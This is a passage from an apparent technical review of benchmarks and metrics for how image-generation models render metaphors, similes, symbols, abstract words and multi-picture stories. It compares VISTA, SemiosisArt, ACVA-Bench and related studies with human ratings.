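Only 33.6% of the pictures fully avoided showing the vehicle, while 57.9% scored 0 or 1 on this question. On each of the other three questions, more than 70% got full marks. The error occurred in all four languages. Idioms were consistently difficult, and comparisons based on a visible or audible resemblance were somewhat easier.

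About 82% of the pictures got full marks for figurative meaning, so at least 40% got full marks for meaning but only 0 or 1 for avoiding the vehicle. Because the V-Score is lenient towards such pictures, an average in the high seventies is weak evidence that the pictures avoided the vehicle. The share of pictures that fully avoid it is more informative.

For the comparison with TIFA, GPT-5.5 wrote five questions for each of 40 prompts without seeing the labels for tenor and vehicle. Of the 200 pictures, 168 got a perfect TIFA-like score, although their V-Scores varied widely. The two scores were practically unrelated (Spearman's ρ = −0.042). GPT-Image-2 ranked first on the TIFA-like score and fourth on the V-Score, while Grok Imagine ranked last on the TIFA-like score and first on the V-Score.

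These rankings rest on small differences. Each model's pictures were tested with 200 TIFA-like questions in total, so GPT-Image-2's 98.5 means 3 wrong answers and Grok Imagine's 92.0 means 16. The correlation was also limited because 84% of the pictures tied for the top score. The ties are better evidence than the rankings because they show that most of the pictures passed every TIFA-like question. A second judge, Qwen3.8-Max, gave the same 200 pictures slightly lower V-Scores and swapped only the models in third and fourth place.

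### Why DALL·E 2 scores almost as high as newer models

DALL·E 2's V-Score is within two points of the best model's, although a model from 2022 would normally be much further behind. Chance could account for a gap of this size, since the vehicle question alone gives the scores of individual pictures a standard deviation of about 11 points, and each model generated fewer than 200 pictures.

One reason is that the other three questions are easy. On each of them, between 69% and 82% of DALL·E 2's pictures got full marks, much like the newer models'. Many prompts have a simple subject, such as an island or a sunset, and drawing it in finer detail doesn't raise the V-Score. The order of the options may also compress the scores. The options run from most to least faithful, so a judge that favours the first one when unsure would raise every model's score.

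The newer models have no clear advantage on the vehicle question. Developers have mostly trained and tested them on literal prompts, where drawing everything the prompt mentions is right. The result doesn't seem to come from older models overlooking part of the sentence and so leaving the vehicle out, because DALL·E 2 had the largest share of pictures that scored zero on this question.

DALL·E 2's result is still surprising because three quarters of the test prompts are in Chinese, Japanese or Arabic. The test would be worth repeating, but OpenAI scheduled DALL·E 2 and 3 to shut down on May 12, 2026 (*Deprecation Reminder*). GPT-Image-2, which was also tested, is no longer OpenAI's newest image model, since OpenAI announced a successor in November (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026).

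### The check against human ratings

Twelve people answered the same four questions about 30 pictures. Spearman's ρ between their average V-Scores and the judge's was 0.939, and the average difference was 6.3 points. The raters also agreed closely with one another.

With only 30 pictures, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.87 and 0.97. Even the lower end is high, but the sample is too small to show whether the judge is equally reliable in all four languages or for all kinds of figures of speech. The participants also used the benchmark's questions and marks, so their agreement with GPT-5.5 shows only that it interprets the pictures much as people do. Nobody asked them for an overall verdict, so the check doesn't show whether people would agree with the V-Score, for example in giving a picture with an unwanted dragon 70 points out of 100.

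### Stating the roles before generation

Ma and colleagues also tried to prevent the error. Their method, VISTA-Guard, uses a language model to identify the tenor and the vehicle in the prompt. The language model then writes additional instructions for the image model to keep the tenor as the subject, leave out the vehicle, and convey the vehicle's qualities through things like shape, colour and light. For an Arabic prompt that compares a sunset to wine, the original picture had a wine glass in the foreground. With the instructions, the image model drew a crimson sky without a glass, and the V-Score rose from 80 to 100.

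Across the five models, the average V-Score rose by 7.90 points, and the mark for avoiding the vehicle, which is out of 3, rose by 1.08. A general warning against adding unnecessary objects, which included an instruction not to turn figurative language into extra objects, raised the V-Score by only 1.31 points and left the vehicle mark almost unchanged. The improvement therefore seems to come from naming the specific vehicle.

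The 1.08 rise on the vehicle question added 10.8 points to the V-Score, so the instructions must also have lowered the combined contribution of the other three questions by about 2.9 points. Some pictures may have lost part of the figurative meaning along with the vehicle, or become less coherent.

### Similes with detectable vehicles

In August 2026, Wang, Ozaki and colleagues measured the same error with an object detector in *Simile Understanding in Text-to-Image Models*. They chose 80 vehicles (the things a simile compares its subject to) that the detector can recognize, such as a giraffe, a knife and a potted plant, and combined them with 14 sentence patterns, such as "like" and "as if". Four language models wrote candidate sentences, and for each sentence the other three models answered four yes-or-no questions about its quality. The researchers kept the 1,576 of 9,108 sentences that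 passed every check.

Five image models each generated one picture per sentence. The table gives the share of pictures in which the detector found the vehicle. Three people also rated 100 pictures from each model, on a scale of 1 to 5, for how clearly the vehicle was present and how well the picture reflected the whole sentence. The table gives the averages of these ratings.

| Image model | Vehicle detected | Vehicle present (people) | Sentence reflected (people) |
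|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 29.8% | 2.27 | 3.45 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 32.5% | 2.51 | 3.16 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 34.9% | 2.28 | 3.48 |
| PixArt | 49.5% | 3.35 | 3.21 |
| Qwen-Image | 61.4% | 3.96 | 2.85 |

The detector's results correlated with people's ratings of the vehicle's presence (rank correlation 0.80). The more clearly people saw the vehicle, the less they thought the picture reflected the sentence (ρ = −0.61). CLIPScore rose with how visible the vehicle was (0.39) but was almost unrelated to how well the picture reflected the sentence (−0.10), and PickScore's correlations were similar. These results support VISTA's main finding with a different kind of test.

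Qwen-Image drew the vehicle most often, although people in the GenEval audit judged it much better at literal prompts than FLUX.1-dev or Stable Diffusion 3.5. This would be expected if training on literal prompts teaches a model to draw every noun, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. Many of the failures also depend on the sentence. Qwen-Image had up to five new attempts at each sentence, stopping at the first picture without the vehicle. For 24.4% of the sentences, every new attempt included it. If each attempt had the same 61.4% chance of including the vehicle, this would have happened for fewer than 10% of the sentences.

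A detector applies the same rule to every picture, but it can't determine why an object is there. One sentence compares an old man on a park bench to a potted plant, which a park might well contain anyway. Wang and colleagues also note that a picture without the vehicle doesn't prove that the model understood the simile. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew the vehicle much less often than PixArt, but people didn't think its pictures reflected the sentences any better. The V-Score includes a question about figurative meaning, which is meant to measure what the detector can't.

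### Pictures that should show the vehicle

Some requests require the image to show the vehicle. An advertisement might use bullets to suggest that french fries are deadly, and viewers must recognize both the bullets and the fries to understand it. In *Blending Concepts*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built VMetaphor-Bench from 1,500 such visual metaphors they collected from Pinterest, an image-sharing site. For each, they wrote a short prompt that gives the tenor, the vehicle and the intended message, and a longer one that describes the picture in detail.

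A judge model answers 9,594 multiple-choice questions about the tenor and vehicle, how the picture combines them, its message, and which part of the vehicle corresponds to which part of the tenor. The options appear in random order, unlike VISTA's. The best of 11 image models, GPT Image 1.5, scored 85.4% overall with the short prompts. It scored 93.6% for showing the right things, 78.1% for how it combined them, and 76.5% for the correspondences.

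The questions about the message are probably too easy, because recognizing the right message among four options is easier than working it out from the picture. OmniGen2, the weakest model, scored 77.1% on them, but the pictures averaged 2.53 out of 5 when the judge rated how clearly they conveyed the message without explanation.

Chen and colleagues distinguish three ways of combining the tenor and vehicle. A picture can merge them into one object, place them side by side, or use replacement, which shows only one and leaves the viewer to infer the other from context, like a tree growing where a lamp's bulb should be. Across all the models, the judge found the requested arrangement in 67.9% of the pictures meant to merge the two and 69.2% of those meant to place them side by side, but in only 18.9% of those meant to use replacement. Most of the failed replacements showed both things. As in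 VISTA, the models drew something they should have left for the viewer to infer. The exact percentages are uncertain, since the judge's balanced accuracy against human answers was only 71% for this question, compared with 80% across all the questions.

Visual puns based on idioms also need to show the object the idiom names. A picture for "butterflies in the stomach" might show a nervous person with actual butterflies. In *Visual Puns from Idioms* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a detailed prompt for an idiom, Qwen-Image draws it, and a vision-language model tries to name the idiom from the picture. If the vision-language model fails, the system revises the prompt and tries again, with at most five pictures per idiom. The best combination of models, with Claude Sonnet 4 writing the prompts and GPT-5 naming the idioms, succeeded on 79.8% of 1,000 English idioms.

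This test may reward a literal picture. A model can name the idiom from a picture of cats and dogs falling from the sky, even if the picture gives no sense of heavy rain. When the researchers used each idiom alone as the prompt, GPT-5 still named 52.3% of them. The result also depends on which model is guessing. With the same prompt writer, Mistral-Small-3.2 succeeded only 29.4% of the time. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would understand the puns or find them funny.

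The V-Score and these two tests can therefore produce opposite results for the same picture. The V-Score would deduct up to 30 points for the bullets among the fries or the butterflies around the nervous person, but the pictures would fail the other two tests without them. Which score is right depends on what the user wants. Someone who types the sentence about the island may want an illustration for a novel or a playful poster with a dragon in the sea. Ma and colleagues allow for this in VISTA-Guard, which should leave a prompt alone if the writer wants both things to appear or intends a visual pun. But the writer's intention isn't always clear from the sentence. It is safer to ask the writer beforehand whether the vehicle should be visible, absent or only suggested, and grade the picture accordingly.

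### Literal readings by judge models

Even if the intent is clear, a judge model may prefer a literal picture. In *More Than Meets the Eye* (He, 2026), eight vision-language models rated pictures for 100 English noun compounds such as "night owl". One picture shows the literal meaning, an owl at night, and another shows the idiomatic meaning, a person who stays up late. The models saw only the compound, without a sentence that would settle its meaning. The study measures literal bias as

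bias = score of the literal picture − score of the idiomatic picture

InternVL3, for example, gave the two pictures for "night owl" scores of 0.92 and 0.55, a bias of 0.37. All eight models had a positive median bias. The median was 0.24 to 0.26 for three encoders similar to CLIP, 0.13 to 0.17 for three open models, and about 0.06 for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The three groups used different kinds of score (cosines, probabilities of "yes" and the model's stated confidence), so these figures don't measure how much less biased GPT-5 is than CLIP. Replacing the detailed pictures with simple icons reduced the bias in every model, although the icons' flat style may have contributed to the reduction.

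Some people who type just "night owl" want the bird, so a preference for the owl is a problem only when the writer meant the person. VQAScore would give the vision-language model only the prompt and could then rank the owl first. Stating the meaning helps only partly. When given a short explanation of the intended sense and five pictures to choose from, GPT-5 and Claude together were right 78.5% of the time with detailed pictures and 91.3% with icons. The study covers only English noun compounds, so the size of the bias may differ for similes or other languages.

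The bias doesn't seem to come from a failure to understand idioms in text. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that language models tend to read an ambiguous idiom figuratively when given only text. A literal picture also doesn't always move a model towards the literal meaning. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) had 13 vision-language models judge how figuratively a phrase was used in each of 200 sentences, and told them to ignore any accompanying picture. Adding a picture changed about 20% of the answers, whether it showed the right meaning or the wrong one. Where the two pictures led to different answers, only 37% of the changes went towards the meaning shown. Overall agreement with people stayed at about 54%, so the changes weren't visible in the average.

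Researchers who use a judge model for figurative prompts can reduce both problems by deciding what the phrase means before the judge sees any picture. VISTA does this by labelling the tenor and vehicle in advance and writing its questions around them. The judge then only has to check whether a dragon is standing on the beach. The question about figurative meaning still leaves more room for a literal bias, which may be one reason so many pictures got full marks for meaning despite showing the vehicle.

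## Symbols and abstract ideas in SemiosisArt and ACVA-Bench

A symbol has to appear in the picture, unlike the dragon in "dragon-shaped island", and the difficulty is working out what it stands for. An object detector can find a black coat over a chair, but it can't determine whether the coat suggests mourning or only cold weather. Two benchmarks from 2026 test this kind of meaning. SemiosisArt mostly uses religious, literary and artistic subjects whose symbols have established meanings. ACVA-Bench gives an image model a single abstract word, such as "loyalty" or "freedom".

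### Resemblance, convention and factual connection

SemiosisArt draws on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's theory of signs. In *What Is a Sign?* (1894), Peirce distinguishes three ways in which one thing can stand for another. An icon resembles what it stands for, as a drawing of a chair does. An index has a physical connection with what it stands for. For example, a weathercock shows the direction of the wind because the wind turns it. A symbol gets its meaning from usage. The word "marriage" doesn't look like a marriage, but English speakers have learned what it refers to.

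One sign can work in several ways at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs*, Peirce came to doubt that pure icons or indices exist. A photograph resembles its subject and is also physically connected to it, because light from the subject produced the image. A generated picture has no such connection to a real scene, but things inside the picture can still indicate other things, as a puddle under an umbrella indicates rain.

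In the dim room from the funeral example, the shapes on the screen resemble a chair and a coat. The coat's black colour suggests mourning by convention, and the second place setting indicates that somebody laid it, perhaps out of habit. In the cheerful dinner, the balloons suggest a celebration by convention, and the woman laughing towards the kitchen indicates that the chair's owner will be back in a minute. The empty chair indicates a permanent absence in the first picture but only a brief one in the second.

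### The chain from intent to viewer

Jiang (2026), in *On Semiotic-Grounded Interpretive Evaluation of Generative Art*, describes image generation as a chain of interpretations. A person has a meaning in mind and writes a prompt. The image model turns the prompt into an internal representation and draws a picture from it. A viewer then works out a meaning from the picture. Some of the meaning can get lost at every step: the prompt may leave something out, the image model may take a symbol literally, and the viewer may not recognize it. The paper defines the quality of the whole process as

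quality = −(distance between the intended meaning and the meaning the viewer recovers)

Nobody can observe the intended meaning, so Jiang substitutes what a model infers from the prompt. This makes the idea usable, but the measurement misses anything the writer left out of the prompt. The writer of the funeral prompt may know whose chair it is, for example, but that knowledge isn't part of the measurement. A judge model decides which of two pictures is closer to the inferred meaning, without the method ever computing a distance.

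Jiang argues that common scores compare features of the prompt with features of the picture, and that this works when a picture conveys its meaning by resemblance but becomes unreliable when it relies on convention or factual connection. This is plausible for DSG, whose questions mostly concern visible things, but less obvious for CLIPScore. CLIP learned from captions, and if enough pictures of doves came with captions about peace, it would have learned that convention too. The claim therefore needs testing against people's judgments.

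### The comparisons in SemiosisArt

Twelve experts with art training or studio experience helped write the prompts. One prompt asks for Odysseus and the Sirens as a maritime safety sign. Another asks for the scene that the "Tears in Rain" monologue evokes, and rules out a literal man standing in the rain. For each of the 187 prompts, five of 16 image models generated one picture each, 935 in all. The five pictures for each prompt form ten pairs, which gives 1,870 comparisons in total. For each pair, the experts chose the picture that better conveyed the prompt's intended meaning, and the majority choice became the reference answer.

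The table gives Kendall's τ between each method and the experts, averaged over the prompts. The ArtCoT method uses a vision-language model to reason about a picture's artistic qualities.

| Method | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.00 |
| CLIPScore | 0.04 |
| DSG | 0.15 |
| PickScore | 0.20 |
| VIEScore | 0.24 |
| ArtCoT | 0.29 |
| SemJudge with Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.53 |
| SemJudge with Qwen-3.5-35B | 0.67 |
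| SemJudge with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.75 |
| Majority of lay people | 0.79 |

Without ties, a τ of 0.04 means that a metric chooses the experts' preferred picture in about 52% of pairs, and 0.20 means about 60%. SemJudge, the paper's proposed method, reaches roughly 77% to 87%, depending on the underlying model. The experts don't seem to have simply chosen the prettier picture, because two scores that rate only technical quality or beauty had correlations of 0.02 and 0.03 with the experts' choices.

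Besides resemblance, CLIP's input limits could also explain CLIPScore's result. One prompt, which retells a Chinese legend about a stone left over from mending the sky, is far longer than the 77 tokens CLIP accepts. Others include a reference picture, which CLIP's text encoder can't process. The results are strong evidence against using CLIPScore or ImageReward on such material, but the comparison leaves out VQAScore, another common score, which uses one question about the whole prompt and had done much better than DSG on complex prompts.

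DSG again did much better at ranking image models than at choosing between pictures. Its ranking of the 16 models correlated with the experts' ranking (Spearman's ρ = 0.68). A developer could use it to find the stronger models for symbolic subjects, but it would give an artist little help in choosing between two pictures.

### How SemJudge compares two pictures

SemJudge uses an ordinary vision-language model without further training, and works in three steps:

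1. The model reads the prompt and infers its overall meaning. It then picks out three to five important parts and writes down what each stands for, what effect it should have, and whether it works by resemblance, convention or factual connection.
2. The model does the same for both pictures. Where a part has a definite location, it draws a box around it.
3. The model compares the analyses and chooses the picture that better fulfils the intended meaning, giving reasons that refer to particular parts.

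Jiang calls each analysis a hierarchical semiosis graph, because it links the parts to the overall meaning. For the funeral prompt, the graphs might contain entries like these, which are invented:

| Source | Part | What it stands for | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "set for two" | Somebody laid a place for the person who died | Factual connection |
| Prompt | "the evening after the funeral" | The household is in mourning | Factual connection |
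| Dim room | Black coat over the chair | Mourning | Convention |
| Cheerful dinner | Balloons on the lamp | A birthday | Convention |
| Cheerful dinner | Woman laughing towards the kitchen | The other person is nearby | Factual connection |

The judge could then choose the dim room because mourning appears in the analyses of both the prompt and the picture. DSG gave the two pictures the same score, since it only checked for the furniture.

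People can also check the graphs. In one study, 70 raters scored SemJudge's explanations higher than those of other methods for depth, for helping people understand the picture, and for citing evidence. The boxes were less convincing. People found 74.7% satisfactory when Gemini drew them but only 52.7% when the smallest Qwen model did, so nearly half of that model's boxes would be poor evidence for the claims attached to them.

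### How much comes from the underlying model

SemJudge refers to both a procedure and whichever model carries it out. To separate their effects, Jiang tested models with and without the graphs.

| Judge model | Graph | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-9B | None | 0.48 |
| Qwen-9B | Standard, built by Qwen-9B | 0.55 |
| Qwen-9B | More complex, built by Qwen-9B | 0.51 |
| Qwen-9B | More complex, built by Gemini | 0.57 |
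| Gemini | More complex, built by Gemini | 0.73 |

Qwen-9B reached 0.48 without any graph, compared with 0.15 when it answered DSG's questions and 0.24 when it followed VIEScore's procedure. Much of SemJudge's lead over those methods therefore comes from asking a capable model directly which picture conveys the meaning better. Adding the standard graph raised the score by 0.07, or about 3 to 4 more correct pairs in every 100. Replacing Qwen-9B with Gemini as the judge, while keeping the same graph, raised it by 0.16.

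Graphs helped weaker judges more. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen model had a τ of −0.04 on its own and 0.27 with Gemini's graphs, but Gemini had already done much of the interpreting when it made them. The experiment has no result for Gemini without a graph, so it doesn't show whether the procedure still helps a strong model.

Knowing what symbols mean isn't enough to pick the better picture either. SemJudge with Qwen-9B correctly answered 86.1% of 600 multiple-choice questions about the pictures' symbolism, compared with 81.5% for lay people. But lay people agreed with the experts much more closely on which picture was better.

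### The test for a bias towards resemblance

To test the claim about common scores, six experts rated every prompt and picture from 1 to 7 on how much it relied on resemblance, convention and factual connection. The net rating is

net resemblance = resemblance − (convention + factual connection) / 2

The Odysseus safety sign had ratings of 3.8, 6.8 and 3.0. Subtracting the average of the last two from the first gives 3.8 − 4.9 = −1.1. A prompt for a portrait of an anime character had ratings of 6.4, 3.4 and 1.8, which gives 3.8. Each comparison's score is the prompt's value plus the average of the two pictures' values. Jiang then took the average score where a method agreed with people and subtracted the average score where it disagreed. A positive difference means the method does better when meaning depends on resemblance.

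The difference was 0.126 for PickScore, 0.087 for DSG, 0.086 for ImageReward and 0.182 for ArtCoT, and all four were statistically significant. This supports a milder version of the claim, that these methods are better at judging resemblance than other kinds of meaning. Part of the difference may be because prompts that rely on resemblance are easier for everyone. Running the same test on the lay people's choices would help settle this.

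SemJudge's difference was −0.010, which suggests no bias, but the estimate is imprecise. Its confidence interval has only a lower limit, −0.157. If the uncertainty is about the same in both directions, the true difference could be as high as 0.14, which is larger than PickScore's. The result therefore doesn't rule out a bias as strong as those of the older scores.

### Settled and contested meanings

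Jiang chose subjects with established meanings so that people could agree on the answers. The subjects come from Christian, East Asian, Hindu and Islamic traditions and from modern art. Many of the prompts name their source. Anyone who knows the parable of the Prodigal Son can look for a father welcoming his son home, even when the prompt sets the story in the video game Minecraft. The funeral prompt doesn't refer to a story like this, so viewers have to decide for themselves what an empty chair conveys.

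The selection process then removed disputed items. At least 13 lay people judged each comparison, and the quality control used 38,155 of their judgments. Comparisons with less than 60% agreement counted as unreliable, and a prompt needed at least four reliable comparisons to stay in the benchmark. Over three rounds, experts revised failed prompts and the models generated new pictures. If "agreement" means the share of people who chose the same picture, the rule is fairly loose, because with 13 judges a vote of eight to five is enough, and random choices would produce at least that much agreement 58% of the time. Some disagreement remained, with a final Cohen's κ of 0.58.

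The lay people's 0.79 is the score of a majority vote, which is more reliable than one person's choice, and the benchmark kept prompts on which lay people tended to agree. A single lay person would probably score lower, and the majority might also score lower on the discarded prompts.

SemiosisArt therefore measures whether a picture conveys a meaning that people largely share. It cannot record that some viewers feel grief at a picture while others feel nothing, because each comparison has one right answer. Jiang acknowledges that minority traditions and contemporary conceptual art may be poorly represented, since stable shared judgments about them are hard to obtain. SemJudge's correlation of 0.75 does not indicate how well SemJudge would evaluate such art.

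### A single word as the prompt

SemiosisArt's prompts give a subject and often a style. *ACVA-Bench* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the model only an abstract word, with instructions to express it in a picture and include no text. The benchmark uses 150 Chinese words, 25 from each of six categories, including emotions, social situations and communication. Six image models each generated three pictures per word, for a total of 2,700.

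A prompt like this can't be split into separate facts to check, so TIFA could only generate a question like "does this show loyalty?", which leaves the whole judgement to the vision-language model. Wang and colleagues instead wrote a rubric for each word, starting from dictionary definitions. A language model broke each definition into parts, such as who is involved and how they relate, and turned them into questions. Seven graduate students in linguistics then removed, added and reworded questions and set their weights. The rubrics contain more than 700 questions in total.

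A judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, gives each question 0 if the picture doesn't express the condition, 0.5 if it does so partly and 1 if it does so fully. With w for a question's weight and r for its mark, the score is

S = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

A picture passes if S is at least 0.6. The questions below follow the paper's illustration for "loyalty", which ranks them only as medium, high or highest priority. The weights, pictures and marks are invented.

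| Question | Weight | Dog lying on its owner's grave | Two friends standing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a lasting relationship, and not just a single event? | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Does one party show sustained support or allegiance? | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Is one party turned towards, protecting or standing by the other? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Does something such as linked hands or a ring show attachment? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
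| Does the picture avoid betrayal and abandonment? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **5.5/8 = 0.69** | **2/8 = 0.25** |

The rubric doesn't require a dog, a soldier or any other particular symbol, so very different pictures can pass. One debatable mark can still change the result. If the judge decides that a dog can't support a dead owner and gives 0 for the second question, the first picture drops to 4/8 and fails. The last question is easy to satisfy, since an unrelated picture, such as one of a teapot, also shows no betrayal.

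### Pass rates and repeated symbols

The third column of numbers shows how many words met two conditions. The model's three pictures for the word differed from each other less than the median for all six models, and so did a vision-language model's descriptions of the pictures' central metaphors.

| Image model | Average score | Pictures that passed | Words with little variety (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
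| GPT-Image-2 | 0.874 | 90.4% | 112 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 0.781 | 79.6% | 49 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 0.556 | 53.6% | 65 |
| GLM-Image | 0.531 | 48.7% | 19 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.170 | 12.7% | 26 |
| NextStep-1.1 | 0.155 | 10.2% | 37 |

In the GenEval audit, people judged 92.4% of Qwen-Image's pictures correct, so drawing named objects well doesn't mean that a model can choose objects to express an idea. Some commercial systems may silently expand a short prompt before drawing it, which may contribute to the gap between models.

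Words about communication were the hardest, averaging 0.364, compared with 0.641 for words about physical things, space and quantity. "Excuse" averaged 0.17. An excuse depends on what somebody says and why, and the ban on text makes that harder to show.

GPT-Image-2 had the highest pass rate and the least variety. It repeatedly drew wedding rings and hearts for "marriage" and a bird in flight for "freedom". The high pass rate and low variety are connected because people understand a symbol, in Peirce's sense, only if they have learned it, and viewers are most likely to recognize the most familiar symbols. A stock symbol can satisfy the rubric every time, but it won't help a user who associates the idea with something else, such as marriage with two people doing the dishes.

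Variety alone isn't a sign of success either, because a model that can't depict "freedom" may draw three unrelated pictures. For 31.3% of the words, NextStep-1.1 varied the style and composition more than the metaphor, so its pictures for those words looked different but expressed the same idea. The figures for individual words are rough because each word has only three pictures.

De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*, used more pictures per prompt and compared the results with people's ideas. They took 70 values, such as success and freedom, wrote a positive and a negative prompt for each, and had four image models draw every prompt 50 times, for 28,000 pictures. For "a successful person", 62.8% of the pictures showed a man in a suit at an office desk. To measure variety, the researchers grouped the pictures by situation and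 calculated

effective number of situations = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

where each p is the share of pictures showing one situation. If half show an office and half a beach, the result is 2. If 90% show an office, it is only 1.2. The models averaged 3.46, while answers from an earlier survey of people in several countries gave 15.20. For success, people also mentioned exams and athletic training. The comparison is approximate, as the researchers acknowledge. The survey asked many people for situations in which a value matters, whereas each image model drew the same prompt repeatedly.

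The models can draw other scenes when a prompt describes them. For the 20 values with the least variety, De Rosa Palmini and colleagues had a language model describe missing scenes, such as people of different ages celebrating at home for "success". Adding these to the prompts raised the effective number of visual types for the image model FLUX.2 from 3.3 to 18.7. A large increase was almost guaranteed because each value received 20 new scenes, but the result does show that the office is a default the model can depart from.

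### How far to trust the rubric

Three people used the same rubrics to score 90 of the pictures in ACVA-Bench. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.62 on average (Spearman's ρ), and the judge model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.36. If the raters' errors were independent, the highest correlation any scorer could reach with their scores would be about 0.79, far above the judge model's. With only 90 pictures, the judge model's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.53.

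The judge model and the raters agreed exactly in 46.3% of cases, compared with 69.6% for pairs of people. Their ratings were within one level of each other in 91.1% of cases, but random ratings on the three-level scale would be that close 78% of the time. The pass rates are therefore too uncertain to take literally, and GPT-Image-2's 90.4% doesn't mean that people would recognize the idea in nine out of ten pictures. The gap between pass rates of 90% and 10% is too large to dismiss as noise, although Wang and colleagues caution that the check doesn't guarantee that the models are ranked correctly.

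In another of the benchmark's tests, a second judge model saw a picture and chose which of two related words had been the prompt. It was right 81.5% of the time overall and always right for "marriage" and "family", but only 47.2% of the time for "oath" and "promise", where guessing would give 50%. Qwen-Image's pictures were the easiest to tell apart, at 90.6%, although only 12.7% passed the rubric. A single clue, such as a wedding dress, may be enough to choose between two words without expressing the full meaning of either. The rubric may also be too strict for simple pictures, and the study has too few human ratings to decide between these explanations.

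Wang and colleagues also compared the rubric's scores with embedding similarity, the cosine between a picture's embedding and the word's. Within each model's own pictures, the correlation was slightly positive, from 0.06 to 0.23, so higher similarity is a weak sign of a better picture when choosing among one model's pictures. Across all 2,700 pictures, the correlation was −0.35. This negative figure must come from differences between models, because the models that did well on the rubric tended to produce pictures with lower similarity to the word. The disagreement between the two measures doesn't establish which is right, and the rubric's own agreement with people is modest.

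### Colours that people associate with ideas

Colour can convey an idea without any symbolic object, and people rarely agree on a single right colour. For *ColorConceptBench*, Ruan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) therefore collected a range of answers by having 168 designers colour sketches for 1,281 concepts, such as "mango", "rotten mango" and "lonely cabin". They kept 6,369 of the coloured sketches. For each concept, they compared the designers' colours with those of seven open image models using the earth mover's distance, the least total change needed to turn one mix of colours into the other. When the prompt added an adjective, the models changed an object's colours about 78% as much as the designers did for visible states such as "rotten" and 69% as much for emotional words such as "lonely". OmniGen2 gave a "cozy" cabin and a "lonely" one almost the same colours.

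In a check with 36 people, the earth mover's distance correlated with their judgments more strongly than the other measures did (Spearman's ρ = 0.55). The participants saw the designers' versions and chose which model's picture was closer, so the check tested the match with the designers' colours and doesn't show whether a cabin looked lonely. Most of the designers came from one cultural region, and the benchmark leaves out purely abstract subjects such as "freedom". Its method could still suit connotations people disagree about, because if half the designers painted the lonely cabin grey and half painted it blue, the standard would include both colours.

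## Stories told in one picture and in several

In a picture generated from the funeral prompt, a black coat and grey light can suggest mourning. But to understand the story, a viewer has to work out what happened earlier and why somebody laid a second place at the table. If the story runs over several pictures, the viewer also has to recognize the same people from one picture to the next.

### Why an average ignores order and identity

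Suppose a writer splits a version of the funeral story into three captions, and an image model draws one picture for each. The scores are invented.

| Picture | Caption | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A woman stands at a grave | 0.80 |
| 2 | She lays the dinner table for two | 0.70 |
| 3 | She sits down opposite an empty chair | 0.75 |

The simplest score for the whole sequence is the average:

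(0.80 + 0.70 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.75

Now move the first picture and its caption to the end. The average is

(0.70 + 0.75 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.75

The two versions get the same score even though changing the order of the pictures changes the story. In the first, a widow lays a place for her dead husband. In the second, a woman waits for somebody who doesn't come to dinner, and the last picture shows why. Any score that adds up how well each picture matches its own caption will be the same for both versions, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

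This only works if each caption moves with its picture. If only the pictures change places, they no longer match their captions and the average should fall. So the average can be used to detect when an image model draws the wrong scene, but not when a caption is wrong. Many story-illustration systems have a language model write the captions first. If it skips an event or puts two in the wrong order, the pictures can still match their captions perfectly.

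The average can also miss a change of face. The second caption refers to the woman only as "she", so a picture of a much younger woman with red hair fits it just as well. If that picture happens to score 0.73, the average rises to 0.76 even though it shows the wrong woman. A program can detect the change by checking whether the pictures are consistent with each other, but this does not test their order. For example, *ContinuityEval*, a method in *CANVAS* (2026), uses vision-language models to check whether characters, backgrounds and movable objects stay the same across pictures, and its reported agreement with people is κ = 0.74.

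*S2ED* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports character consistency for six ways of turning a story into prompts, all with the image model FLUX.1-dev. The paper's own method carries each character's appearance over from one prompt to the next. Twenty people rated the resulting stories from 1 to 5. The table gives CLIPScore as a plain cosine, along with a score for how well a program could recognize the characters.

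| Prompts | CLIPScore | Character recognition (F1) | Character consistency (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain captions | 0.265 | 0.58 | 2.3 |
| Captions with appearance | 0.272 | 0.62 | 2.8 |
| Captions with layout and emotion | 0.279 | 0.60 | 3.1 |
| Written by GPT-5 | 0.284 | 0.63 | 3.2 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.286 | 0.64 | 3.3 |
| S2ED | 0.298 | 0.71 | 4.4 |

People's ratings nearly doubled from the first row to the last, while CLIPScore rose by only 12%. But CLIPScore ranked the six methods in the same order as people did, a rank correlation of 1. The recognition score, which is meant to measure identity, swapped two methods and reached 0.94. CLIPScore compares one picture with one text, so it can't measure whether a character looks the same from one picture to the next. The rankings probably match because the methods that kept characters consistent also produced pictures that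 fitted the text better. A high correlation across a few methods doesn't prove that a score measures the quality people were rating.

### VinaBench

*VinaBench* (Gao, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) contains about 25,000 illustrated stories, most made of film frames, which models annotated in two ways. Commonsense links connect something visible to the words that explain it. In one story, a link connects a husband's sad face to the "bad news" he receives. A woman's green shirt gets no link because nothing in the text implies it. Discourse features record who the characters are, which of them appear in each scene, the time of day, the place and the visual style. Twelve experts checked the annotations of 100 stories. The share of labels they accepted ranged by type from 84.5% for the characters present to 95.5% for visual style.

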